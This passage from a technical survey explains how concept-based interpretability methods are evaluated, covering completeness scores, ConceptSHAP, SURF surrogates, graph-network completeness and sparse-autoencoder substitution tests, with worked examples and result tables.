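where both similarities are averages of inner products. The first half of R favours concepts whose examples lie close together, and the second favours concepts that differ from one another. Yeh and colleagues recommend making λ₁ and λ₂ as large as possible while completeness stays high, usually above 0.95. When they left completeness out of the objective, it fell considerably, both on animal photographs and on artificial images with known concepts. The film-review result therefore shows that four concepts can be nearly complete, but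 a search with another objective might not find such a set.

When classes are uneven, the accuracy of always predicting the most common class is a better baseline than the accuracy of random guessing. If 80% of the reviews were positive, a g that ignored the concept scores and always led to a positive prediction would be right 80% of the time. With a_chance at 0.5 and a_model at 0.9, this would give η = 0.75 without using any concepts.

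### What "sufficient" means

Yeh and colleagues base the score on the assumption that the concept scores of a complete set are a sufficient statistic for the network's output. A summary of some data is a sufficient statistic for a quantity if the rest of the data adds no information about that quantity. For example, if we want to estimate how often a coin lands heads and know that it did so in 60 of 100 independent tosses, we learn nothing more from their order. If the concept scores are sufficient for the network's output, there must be some g for which h(g(concept scores)) is close to that output on every input.

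If even a good g falls well short, the network is probably using information that the concepts leave out. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues suggest that users then look for more concepts. According to the original paper, a high score from concepts that make no sense to people may mean that the network relies on things that are hard to explain.

Accuracy is a weaker test than the assumption requires, because it depends only on which class has the highest probability. If the network gives a review a 51% probability of being positive and the reconstruction changes this to 99%, the prediction is "positive" both times. A set of concepts can therefore have η = 1 and still lose most of the information about the network's confidence.

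### All the concepts but one

Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network whose output depends on every feature because it computes the logical function XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 if an odd number of features are 1 and 0 otherwise. Such a network could have three independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Suppose we know that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The output is then 1 if x₃ = 0 and 0 if x₃ = 1, and the two are equally likely. The same happens with any other values of x₁ and x₂, so two of the three features allow an accuracy of only 0.5:

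η = (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0

Adding x₃ raises η from 0 to 1. With a hundred features, the first 99 would still score 0.

The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that η is not the share of relevant concepts a search has found. A method that adds concepts one at a time and stops when completeness no longer rises would stop immediately in this example.

Yeh and colleagues add that TCAV, which relies on derivatives, might also miss these concepts. A smooth version of XOR with two features is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is 1 when x₂ = 0 and −1 when x₂ = 1. Among the inputs with output 1, half have x₂ = 0 and half have x₂ = 1, so the TCAV score of x₁ is 50%. This score suggests that x₁ has no consistent effect, even though changing it always changes the output.

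### Dividing the score among the concepts

XOR also makes it hard to divide η among the concepts. Each of the three features adds 0 on its own, but removing any one of them from the full set lowers η by 1. Three contributions of 1 would add up to more than the total.

ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' measure of importance, averages over all the cases between these two. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If we add the concepts to an empty set one at a time, each gets credit for the rise in η when it joins. A concept's ConceptSHAP value is its average credit over all possible orders.

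With m concepts there are m! orders. For concept i to join immediately after the concepts in a set S, those concepts must come first, in any of |S|! orders, and the remaining m − |S| − 1 must come afterwards, in any of (m − |S| − 1)! orders. This gives the formula

sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i.

Suppose that concept A alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept B alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.8. There are only two orders:

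| Order | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

In the XOR example, the feature that joins last gets all the credit. Each of the three comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a value of 1/3.

Yeh and colleagues chose the Shapley value because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all the concepts add up to the completeness of the whole set.
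- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every set of other concepts have the same value.
- Dummy: a concept that never changes η has a value of 0.
- Additivity: if someone combines two completeness scores into a weighted sum, the ConceptSHAP values combine with the same weights.

Efficiency holds in this form only if the empty set of concepts has a completeness of 0. If the classes are uneven and the chance level is set too low, the empty set has a positive score, and the values add up to the full score minus the empty set's score.

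Symmetry also makes near-duplicate concepts in a dictionary split their credit. If one concept has a completeness of 0.8 and an exact copy of it adds nothing, each copy gets 0.4. With three copies, each gets about 0.27. The concept looks less important because the search found it more than once, even though the network has not changed. Occlusion would do even worse, giving every copy 0. In an experiment with animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues removed near-duplicates by dropping one of any two concepts whose vectors had an inner product above 0.95, which reduced 70 concepts to 53.

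For the film reviews, the values were as follows:

| Concept | Frequent words in its examples | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 |
| 2 | not, too, doesn't | 0.306 |
| 3 | movies, like, love | 0.174 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 |

The concept with the most enthusiastic words has the lowest ConceptSHAP value. This may be because there are only two classes, so once the negative concepts identify most of the bad reviews, the rest are mostly good and evidence of praise adds little. A low value therefore doesn't mean that the network responds weakly to a concept. The concepts ranked differently when Yeh and colleagues appended typical phrases to reviews.

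### Importance for one class

ConceptSHAP as described so far covers all classes together. To find the concepts that matter for one class, Yeh and colleagues compute a completeness score from the validation inputs with that label:

ηⱼ = (a_concepts,ⱼ − a_chance,ⱼ) / (a_model − a_chance)

The two accuracies in the numerator are for class j alone. The denominator is the same as before, and so is g, which is trained on all classes at once. Applying the Shapley formula to ηⱼ gives each concept's value for class j.

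Because the class scores share a denominator, their average, weighted by class size, is η. By additivity, the per-class ConceptSHAP values average to the overall values in the same way. The shared denominator also allows ηⱼ to exceed 1. For example, if the concepts allowed an accuracy of 0.95 on positive reviews, that class would score (0.95 − 0.5)/0.4 = 1.125.

The class score also doesn't count false positives. If a concept leads g to predict "squirrel" more often, accuracy on squirrels can rise even when many of the new predictions are wrong. These errors lower the scores of other classes, where the concept may get a negative value. Testing whether a concept distinguishes squirrels from other animals therefore also requires its values for the other classes.

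The animal experiment used Inception-V3 and 50 classes. The method produces one set of concepts for all the classes, so it can show what they have in common, whereas ACE searches each class separately. A concept whose examples showed grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another, an oval head with large round black eyes, was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Yeh and colleagues picked the most important concepts to show only from those whose examples lay close to the concept vector.

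*Beyond Rewards* (2022) adapted the per-class version to the behaviour of groups of artificial agents, using the values to pick out trajectories associated with particular outcomes. It used accuracy as the completeness score, without correcting for chance. Neither version can explain a single prediction, because each divides up an accuracy measured over many inputs. Kůr and colleagues contrast this with attribution methods such as occlusion, which divide up the output for one input.

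### The cost of trying every set

The exact formula requires the completeness of every possible set of concepts, and m concepts have 2ᵐ sets. Four concepts have 16 sets, while the 53 in the animal experiment have about 9 × 10¹⁵. If fitting and testing g took one second per set, that experiment would need about 285 million years.

Yeh and colleagues instead used KernelSHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It evaluates a limited number of sets and looks for values s₁, …, sₘ whose sums come close to the measured scores. The method minimises

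Σ w(S) × [η(S) − Σ sᵢ]²

where the inner sum covers the concepts in S, the outer sum covers the sets evaluated, and the weights w(S) are largest for very small and very large sets. If the values must also add up to the completeness of the full set, and the regression includes every set, the result is exactly the Shapley value.

In the example with A and B, the values must add up to 0.8, but the scores for A and B alone are 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. Both sets have the same weight, so the best fit subtracts half of the 0.3 excess from each score and gives 0.45 and 0.35, as before.

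Shapley values computed from a sample of sets are only estimates. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021), which also applies Shapley values to concepts, warns that approximations can slightly break the properties that make these values attractive. The film-review values break the efficiency axiom, which requires them to add up to 0.97, because their sum is 0.901. Four concepts have so few sets that sampling was unnecessary, and the exact formula gives the right total even if g is poorly trained. The gap could come from a regression that doesn't enforce the total, or from a separate training run with a lower η.

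For a sparse autoencoder, even the simplest part of the calculation takes a lot of compute. Measuring each of 73,728 latents on its own would require training g 73,728 times, and testing pairs would require further training runs.

### Correct labels and agreement with the network

The completeness score is meant to measure how well concepts account for the network's predictions, but both accuracies in its formula are measured against the correct labels. The score can therefore miss disagreements between the network and the reconstruction. If each is right on 90% of inputs, η = 1 whether they make the same mistakes and always agree, or make mistakes on different inputs and disagree on 20% of all inputs.

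In the film-review experiment, the network was wrong on 10% of reviews and the reconstruction on about 11.2%. The completeness score η does not measure how often the two disagreed. On the 12,500 test reviews, they could have disagreed on as few as 150 or as many as 2,650, and η would be 0.97 in both cases. The true number is probably nearer the lower end, because the reconstruction passes through the network's own final layers.

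Training makes the problem worse, because it rewards g for producing the correct label even where the network gets it wrong. If g corrects some of the network's mistakes, η rises, possibly above 1, while the reconstruction becomes a less accurate account of the network. This is especially unhelpful to people who want to understand the network's mistakes. If the network classifies an astronaut as a shovel and the reconstruction correctly outputs "astronaut", the completeness score goes up even though the concepts don't explain the network's prediction.

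The simplest remedy is to replace the correct label with the class the network predicts. Kumar and Ahuja describe a measure of this kind from ICE, the early NMF method. It is the share of inputs whose most probable class stays the same after the activation is rebuilt.

Kůr and colleagues go further and compare the outputs themselves, so differences in confidence also count. Their completeness error is

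inf RMSE(f(x), q(concept scores of x))

where f is the network, RMSE is the root mean squared error over inputs, and the infimum is the lowest error that any function q can approach. The function q replaces both g and h.

They proved that this error is at most L times the reconstruction error. To see how tight that limit is, they fitted five kinds of dictionary to ResNet-50, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. The fidelity error, which is at least as large as the completeness error, was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one step earlier. The reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that hardly affect the class scores. A dictionary can therefore be more complete than its reconstruction error suggests.

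### A formula for one yes-or-no concept

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, also replace the correct labels with the network's predictions. In their example, finding out how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decision doesn't require knowing whether the applicant later repaid the loan.

With this change, they proved that no g is needed when there are two classes and one concept that is either present or absent. Let f(x) be +1 if the network predicts "zebra" and −1 if it does not, and let c(x) be +1 if the image has stripes and −1 if it has none. The best accuracy with which anyone can predict f(x) from c(x) is

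½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × P(c(x) = ℓ), summed over ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1

where E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ] is the average prediction among images with that value of the concept.

The function g can give only one prediction for striped images and one for the others, and the best option is the more common prediction in each group. If the average prediction in a group is E, the more common one makes up (1 + |E|)/2 of that group's predictions. Weighting the two groups by size gives the formula.

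Suppose there are 100 images, 20 of them striped. The network predicts "zebra" for 18 of the striped images and for 4 of the other 80. The averages are (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8 and (4 − 76)/80 = −0.9, so the accuracy is

½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.94

Counting gives the same answer, since 18 + 76 = 94 images follow the majority in their group. But the network predicts "zebra" for only 22 images, so always answering "not a zebra" would be right 78% of the time. The stripes therefore raise the accuracy from 0.78, rather than 0.5, to 0.94.

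The formula uses only frequencies, so it would give 0.94 for any network that made these predictions, including one that ignored stripes and recognised zebras by their ears. In general, completeness does not show that a network uses the concepts, because concept scores can be sufficient merely by correlating with whatever it does use.

Feng and colleagues interpret E[f(x) | c(x) = 1] as the sufficiency of the concept and E[c(x) | f(x) = 1], the average of the concept among images assigned to the class, as its necessity. They tested both measures on ResNet-18 with the 13 ImageNet classes in the cat family. Being a cat should be necessary for the prediction "Persian cat", and being a Persian cat should be sufficient for the prediction "cat family". Both measures were high as expected, and low when the researchers substituted wolves.

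Completeness therefore measures sufficiency. Feng and colleagues also link TCAV to necessity, but their proof is for an averaged version of TCAV at the last layer and requires a strong condition. To guarantee a difference below 0.1 between the two measures, the network must assign an input to the class only if its activation lies within about 3 degrees of the class weights. Their "necessity" is also weaker than Ghorbani and colleagues' definition of importance, because a concept can be present in every image of a class without the prediction depending on it.

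### Completeness in graph networks

Some researchers use "completeness score" for a simpler measurement. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) looked for concepts in graph neural networks, which process items connected by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. Each layer updates the activation of an item, or node, using its neighbours' activations. The researchers used k-means to assign each node to one cluster based on its activation in the last layer that does this. They then trained a decision tree to predict the correct label from the cluster and reported its accuracy on test data as the completeness score.

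This score is an ordinary accuracy, with no correction for chance or for the network's own accuracy. The decision tree also replaces the network's remaining layers, which Yeh and colleagues had deliberately kept.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Completeness score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.899 | 0.967 | +0.068 |
| BA-Grid | 0.952 | 1.000 | +0.048 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.957 | 0.965 | +0.008 |
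| BA-Shapes | 0.956 | 0.964 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.955 | 0.949 | −0.006 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.869 | 0.713 | −0.156 |
| BA-Community | 0.990 | 0.678 | −0.312 |

In four of the seven datasets, the tree was more accurate than the network. Magister and colleagues regard scores close to the network's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent its reasoning well. But if both figures for BA-Grid refer to the same nodes, the tree disagreed with the network on all of the 4.8% of nodes that the network got wrong.

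The lowest score, 0.678, comes from BA-Community, an artificial dataset that joins two large random graphs, each with 80 five-node "house" shapes attached. The network classifies each node by which graph it belongs to and whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside the houses, which makes eight classes. Magister and colleagues attribute the low score to the 600 nodes outside the houses. These nodes make up only two of the eight classes, but they dominated the clusters, leaving too few clusters to separate the six kinds of house node.

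This explanation is plausible. After the last layer that combines neighbours, the network classifies each node from that node's activation alone, with an accuracy of 0.990, so the activations must contain the information that the clustering loses. The number of clusters matters in the simpler BA-Shapes dataset, where going from 5 to 10 clusters raised the score from 0.810 to 0.964, but going to 15 brought no further gain.

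Magister and colleagues also recommend more clusters for Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. They write that the concepts describe 71.3% of this dataset, but random guessing between the two classes would score 50% on the same measure. With guesses spread equally across the classes, Yeh and colleagues' correction turns the 0.713 into (0.713 − 0.5)/(0.869 − 0.5) = 0.58. For BA-Community, which has eight classes, it gives (0.678 − 0.125)/(0.990 − 0.125) = 0.64. The correction therefore puts Mutagenicity below BA-Community, although its uncorrected score is higher.

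## How the choice of surrogate changes measured completeness

A completeness score depends on both the concepts and the surrogate, the function that turns concept scores into an output. A flexible surrogate may learn to recover the network's output from concepts that explain very little. For example, if an activation has 512 numbers and researchers choose 512 concept vectors at random, the 512 scores almost certainly determine the activation exactly. A trained surrogate can then recover the activation from those scores and reach perfect completeness.

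### Three surrogates

Kumar and Ahuja break every completeness test into an explanation, a surrogate and a distance. The user receives the explanation, which consists of the concept scores for each class and an importance score for each concept. The surrogate computes an output from the explanation, and the distance measures how far this output is from the network's, averaged over inputs.

They work at the final layer, where the network computes the logit of class i as wᵢ · a + bᵢ. Here a is the activation, wᵢ the class weights and bᵢ a constant. The surrogates used with ICE and ConceptSHAP, and the one Kumar and Ahuja propose under the name Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), estimate this logit as follows:

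ICE: ŷᵢ = wᵢ · (Σₖ uᵢₖvᵢₖ) + bᵢ

ConceptSHAP: ŷᵢ = wᵢ · ψ(uᵢ₁, …, uᵢₖ) + bᵢ

SURF: ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖuᵢₖ + bᵢ

In these formulas, vᵢₖ is the vector of the k-th concept for class i, uᵢₖ is its score and αᵢₖ is the importance shown to the user. ICE rebuilds the activation from the concepts and applies the network's own class weights. ConceptSHAP does the same, but uses a trained map ψ to rebuild the activation. SURF adds up the scores, weighted by their importances, without rebuilding the activation.

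Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be simple, because a person has to carry out its computation mentally to connect an explanation to a prediction. With 101 classes and one concept per class, SURF needs about 200 arithmetic operations per image. ICE needs about 614,000, and ConceptSHAP, which uses a map with a million trained parameters, needs 205 million. Neither ICE nor ConceptSHAP uses the concept importances, so the importance numbers shown to users could be meaningless without affecting the score.

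The older measures also count errors only on the correct class or the top class. SURF counts errors on all C classes, in two ways:

SURF_MAE = (1/C) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

SURF_EMD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

SURF_MAE compares logits, and SURF_EMD compares the class probabilities p computed from them. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, SURF_EMD is ½(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3, the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two match. The two distances complement each other. Adding 2 to every logit gives a SURF_MAE of 2 even though the probabilities don't change. SURF_EMD can stay small despite large errors in the logits of unlikely classes, because these errors may barely affect the probabilities.

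### Randomising the explanation

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on artificial ones whose order they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 101 classes of a dataset called Caltech-101, and made three explanations of it:

- The perfect explanation copies the network. Each class has one concept vector, which is its class weights scaled to unit length, and the importance is the original length of those weights.
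- The half-random explanation keeps these vectors but draws every importance at random between 0 and 1.
- The fully random explanation draws the vectors at random too.

A sound measure should give the perfect explanation a perfect score, and its scores should get worse as the randomness increases. The table shows how often each surrogate's top class matched the network's, followed by SURF_EMD (lower is better), both averaged over ten runs.

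| Explanation | ICE | ConceptSHAP | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% / 0.000 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 100% / 0.000 |
| Half-random | 100% / 0.000 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 97.5% / 0.862 |
| Fully random | 3.3% / 0.882 | 97.6% / 0.125 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

Only SURF passes the test. ICE's surrogate can't detect random importances because it doesn't use importances. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did best with the fully random explanation, matching the network's top class on 97.6% of images. The surrogate's map had learned to extract information about the class from random directions, so the high score was due to the map rather than the concepts.

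The map's failure on the perfect explanation is weaker evidence about ConceptSHAP, because a perfect map exists and training didn't find it. The perfect map multiplies the single score it receives by a fixed vector r, chosen so that r · wᵢ equals the length of wᵢ for every class. This gives 101 equations in 2,048 unknowns, which have a solution as long as the class weights are linearly independent. The map that Yeh and colleagues trained also had an easier task, since it received the scores of all the concepts together instead of one concept per class.

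SURF could hardly have failed on the perfect explanation, because its formula has the same form as the network's final layer. Its large error on the half-random explanation may be partly due to scale. The random importances average 0.5, and the correct class's logit was off by 83% on average, as one would expect if the true importances were around 3 and the logits had shrunk to a sixth of their true size. Shuffling the true importances among the classes would have kept their overall size and tested only whether each was assigned to the right class.

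### Results for seven discovery methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to real discovery methods, with five concepts per class for each method. The sparse autoencoder, which finds one dictionary for all classes, had 505 latents, five of them active at a time. The last row of the table repeats the fully random explanation for comparison, although that explanation had only one concept per class.

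| Method | SURF_MAE | SURF_EMD | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Fully random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best one misplaces about a fifth of the probability. The last four methods have larger logit errors than the random explanation, but two of them, CRAFT and ICE, still usually pick the right class despite getting the sizes of the logits wrong.

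One reason for the errors is that most of these methods look for each class's concepts only in images of that class. To reproduce all 101 logits for a photograph of a chair, SURF also has to express the chair in concepts found in pictures of pianos and crabs. MCD and HU-MCD do better with the same number of concepts, probably because each of their concepts covers several directions. (These two methods also keep a remainder that no concept covers. It makes their reconstructions exact, but users can't interpret it, so Kumar and Ahuja set it to zero.)

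The comparison is also less fair than it looks because importances come in different units. SURF treats a concept's importance as the amount the logit rises per unit of the concept's score, which CRAFT's Sobol indices and ICE's TCAV scores were not designed to measure. In the earlier example, the logit was 3u₁ + 2u₂ − u₃ = 6 for the scores 1, 2 and 1, and the Sobol indices were 0.35, 0.62 and 0.04. With these indices as importances, SURF would estimate the logit as 0.35 × 1 + 0.62 × 2 + 0.04 × 1 = 1.63. The concepts' contributions, 3, 4 and −1, would also give the wrong logit, because they already include the scores and SURF would multiply by the scores again, giving 3 + 8 − 1 = 10. Only the derivatives, 3, 2 and −1, give 6. So contributions, which are the optimal importances in deletion tests at this layer, would score badly under SURF, while derivatives would score well even though they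 can rank the concepts of a particular image in the wrong order.

Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances for MCD and HU-MCD from the class weights, which puts them in the right units. Part of the gap between these methods and CRAFT may therefore come from the importance scores given to the concepts. As SURF suggests, CRAFT's bars would mislead a user who reads them as weights, but they might not mislead one who reads them only as a ranking.

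The ranking of the methods also changed with the network and the task. When a MobileNetV2 predicted attributes of faces, such as whether a person wears glasses, MCD's explanations agreed with it on 96.6% of attributes and the sparse autoencoder's on 81.9%. On VGG11, an older image classifier, the sparse autoencoder had the lowest SURF_EMD, at 0.567, but matched the network's top class on only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. Only two of the methods could explain a network that estimates people's ages. The sparse autoencoder differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO by 32.6. Even 3.67 years is substantial, since the network's own error was about 5 years.

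Adding concepts makes an explanation longer but does not always improve its results. Researchers had usually chosen the number of concepts by habit, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT and ACE. When Kumar and Ahuja increased it on the Caltech-101 task, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two distances. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their curves levelled off, which suggests how many concepts to use. HU-MCD was ahead with few concepts and MCD with many.

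Adding concepts to an explanation can make it worse under SURF, because SURF's sum uses the importances as they are. Some methods, such as Sobol indices and TCAV, produce only positive importances. With these methods, a new concept with a positive score can only push a logit up, even when its real effect on the class is negative. A best-fit reconstruction can't get worse when a concept is added, because it can always give the new concept a score of zero.

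### Linear sums and final layers

SURF assumes that users combine concepts by weighting and adding them. Kumar and Ahuja cite psychological research on working memory to support the preference for short explanations, but they didn't test how people use concept explanations. Users are unlikely to compute the full sum, which has 505 terms when there are five concepts for each of 101 classes. They more plausibly look at the few largest bars for one or two classes, so keeping the explanation simple conflicts with getting every class right. The linear sum makes more sense as a limit on how much the surrogate may compute than as a model of the user.

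A linear surrogate is also exact only at the final layer. Suppose that at an earlier layer there are two independent concepts, each present half the time, and the output is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. If u₁ and u₂ are 1 when their concepts are present and 0 otherwise, the best linear surrogate is 0.25 + 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂. It is off by 0.25 on every input and explains two thirds of the variance, even though the two concepts completely determine the output. If the output instead requires exactly one of the concepts, the best linear surrogate explains none of the variance. A poor score at an earlier layer could therefore mean either that the concepts are wrong or that the network doesn't combine them linearly. Kumar and Ahuja say that SURF does not apply at these layers and leave an extension to future work.

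*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) proposed measuring this limitation directly with a linearity score, the share of variance (R²) in a network's output that a linear surrogate captures. The score would be 2/3 and 0 in the two examples above. In experiments with networks that predict numbers, Eshbaugh found surrogates that agreed closely with the network but missed its gains in accuracy over simpler models. Some predicted the data less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

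### The substitution test in language models

Most work on sparse autoencoders concerns the middle layers of language models, where SURF doesn't apply. Researchers instead put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the network:

1. Run the model on a text and compute its loss, the average of −log(probability of the correct next token).
2. Run it again, replacing every activation at one layer with its reconstruction and leaving all the later layers as they are.
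3. Subtract the first loss from the second.

The surrogate is the same as ICE's, but applied at an earlier layer. The dictionary reconstructs the activation and the network's remaining layers compute the output from it, so there is no extra map to train. The test doesn't involve anything the user reads, such as concept descriptions or importance scores.

A rise in loss of 0.1 means little to most people, so researchers often report the share of the loss that the dictionary recovers:

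(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss when the activations are all zero. The formula resembles the completeness score, with zeroed activations in place of guessing. Its baseline is also easy to beat, because zeroing a model's main stream of activations ruins its predictions. If zeroing raises the loss from 3 to 13, a dictionary that raises it to 3.2 recovers 98%, even though an increase of 0.2 can be large for a language model.

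Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found such a contrast in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of the loss in OpenAI's GPT-4. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Gao and colleagues prefer the second figure because it measures how much of the model's ability is lost. It looks worse partly because language models improve slowly with computing power, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in the computing power used for training.

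A perfect result here, like an exact reconstruction, wouldn't show that the concepts are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation. Researchers have built benchmarks that measure other qualities, but these also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection, and advises against using two of its measures. The others varied more between repetitions and separated good dictionaries from bad ones less well than researchers had assumed.

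### What the average hides

An average rise in loss of 0.05 could mean that the correct token becomes 5% less likely at every position. It could also mean that 99 tokens in 100 are unaffected and the loss on the other one rises by 5, which makes the correct token about 150 times less likely. Errors can also cancel in the average, because a bad reconstruction sometimes raises the probability of the correct token by chance. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found so many extreme values in one set of substitution experiments that it reported the median size of the change instead of the mean.

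The errors also vary across the vocabulary. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) shows that a public set of sparse autoencoders reconstructs frequent tokens better than rare ones. Frequent tokens dominate the average error that training minimises because they appear far more often in the training data. The autoencoders are therefore least accurate for studying how a model handles rare tokens, such as those in unusual names or technical terms.

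The share of variance explained can hide errors in a different way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines language models that produce extremely large values at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the models tested, 70–99.9% of all variance lies along a single direction as a result. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct this direction almost perfectly and get a high score whatever it does with the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variance and the error along it is negligible, then

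share unexplained outside the direction ≈ share unexplained overall / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the total variance (w = 0.97), and the autoencoders leave about 0.4% of the total unexplained. Outside the dominant direction, they miss about 0.4%/0.03 ≈ 13% of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they miss only 0.04% of the total variance but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The problem also occurs in vision models. In DINOv2, 1.3% of the total variance is unexplained, compared with 34.3% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

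Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the hidden error by a third in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. It also reduced the damage in the substitution test by up to 44%. So the high scores had concealed errors that affected the models' predictions, though most of the unexplained variance remained.

Many published dictionaries are much less affected. For the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% larger than the overall unexplained share, while for Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as large. The result can depend on how researchers prepare the activations. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 work on activations scaled to the same length. For one of them, the two shares were nearly equal on the scaled activations, but on the original activations the share outside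 the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall share.

Researchers call what a dictionary leaves out its "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that published figures for dark matter measure different things. Some are shares of the variance in the activations, some are shares of the paths through a network, and others are shares of a set of prompts that people judged. The figures therefore can't be compared.

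It is also unclear how much of the dark matter a larger dictionary would capture. Gao and colleagues found that a curve that levels off above zero fitted their errors better than one that keeps falling. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that no sparse sum of directions can represent.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes a test for structure in the error, which fits a linear map from the activation to the error vector. If the error were pure noise, the activation would not help to predict it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Engels and colleagues in which much of the error was predictable. This could mean that the dictionary has missed real concepts, but it could also result from shrinkage. An autoencoder that captured every concept but made every reconstruction 10% too short would leave an error of exactly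 one tenth of the activation, which a linear map predicts perfectly. *Resurrecting the Salmon* measures this shrinkage separately, by finding the factor that best rescales the reconstruction.

### Training on the output

If the output is what counts, one could train the dictionary on it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared two training objectives for GPT-2 small:

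standard: ‖a − â‖² + φ Σ|uₖ|

end-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ|uₖ|

The second term is the same in both losses and penalises large concept scores so that few latents are active. The first term changes from the error in the activation, a − â, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output with the reconstruction, ŷ, and the normal output, y. The network itself stays fixed.

With the same number of active latents, autoencoders trained end-to-end caused less than 45% of the rise in loss that standard autoencoders did. The standard autoencoders must therefore have used latents for patterns that matter little for the output. But end-to-end training left the network's activations in later layers much further from their normal values, so the network seemed to compute similar outputs in a different way.

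As with the trained surrogate, training had found vectors that make the remaining layers produce the right output but are not necessarily the ones the network normally relies on. Braun and colleagues added a third term that penalises errors in all the later layers, which brought the activations in those layers about as close to normal as standard training did. The table compares three of their autoencoders with similar rises in loss.

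| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third version keeps most of the gain. Like the second, it takes 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the standard one. Because it is trained directly for a low loss, its result in the substitution test is no longer independent evidence. Braun and colleagues accept this and argue that explaining more of the network's performance is worth optimising for. The activations in later layers are then a useful second check, though the third version is trained on those too.

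### Replacing latents with predictions from their descriptions

In all these tests, the surrogate receives the true concept scores, which the autoencoder computes from the activation. Users, however, have only a description of each latent. A stricter test is to predict the scores from the descriptions, decode the predictions with the dictionary and measure the loss.

Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, using short token patterns as descriptions, such as a particular word followed by any other and then a full stop. The results were better than a simple baseline based on pairs of adjacent tokens, and improved with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents.

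Paulo and Belrose used English descriptions. They replaced one feedforward block of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a block's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active at any token. For each latent and each of 10,000 texts, Llama 3 8B used the latent's description to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly it should be active on the last token, making 327 million predictions in total. Llama predicted far too much activity, so the researchers adjusted its ratings to match the distribution of each latent's real activations.

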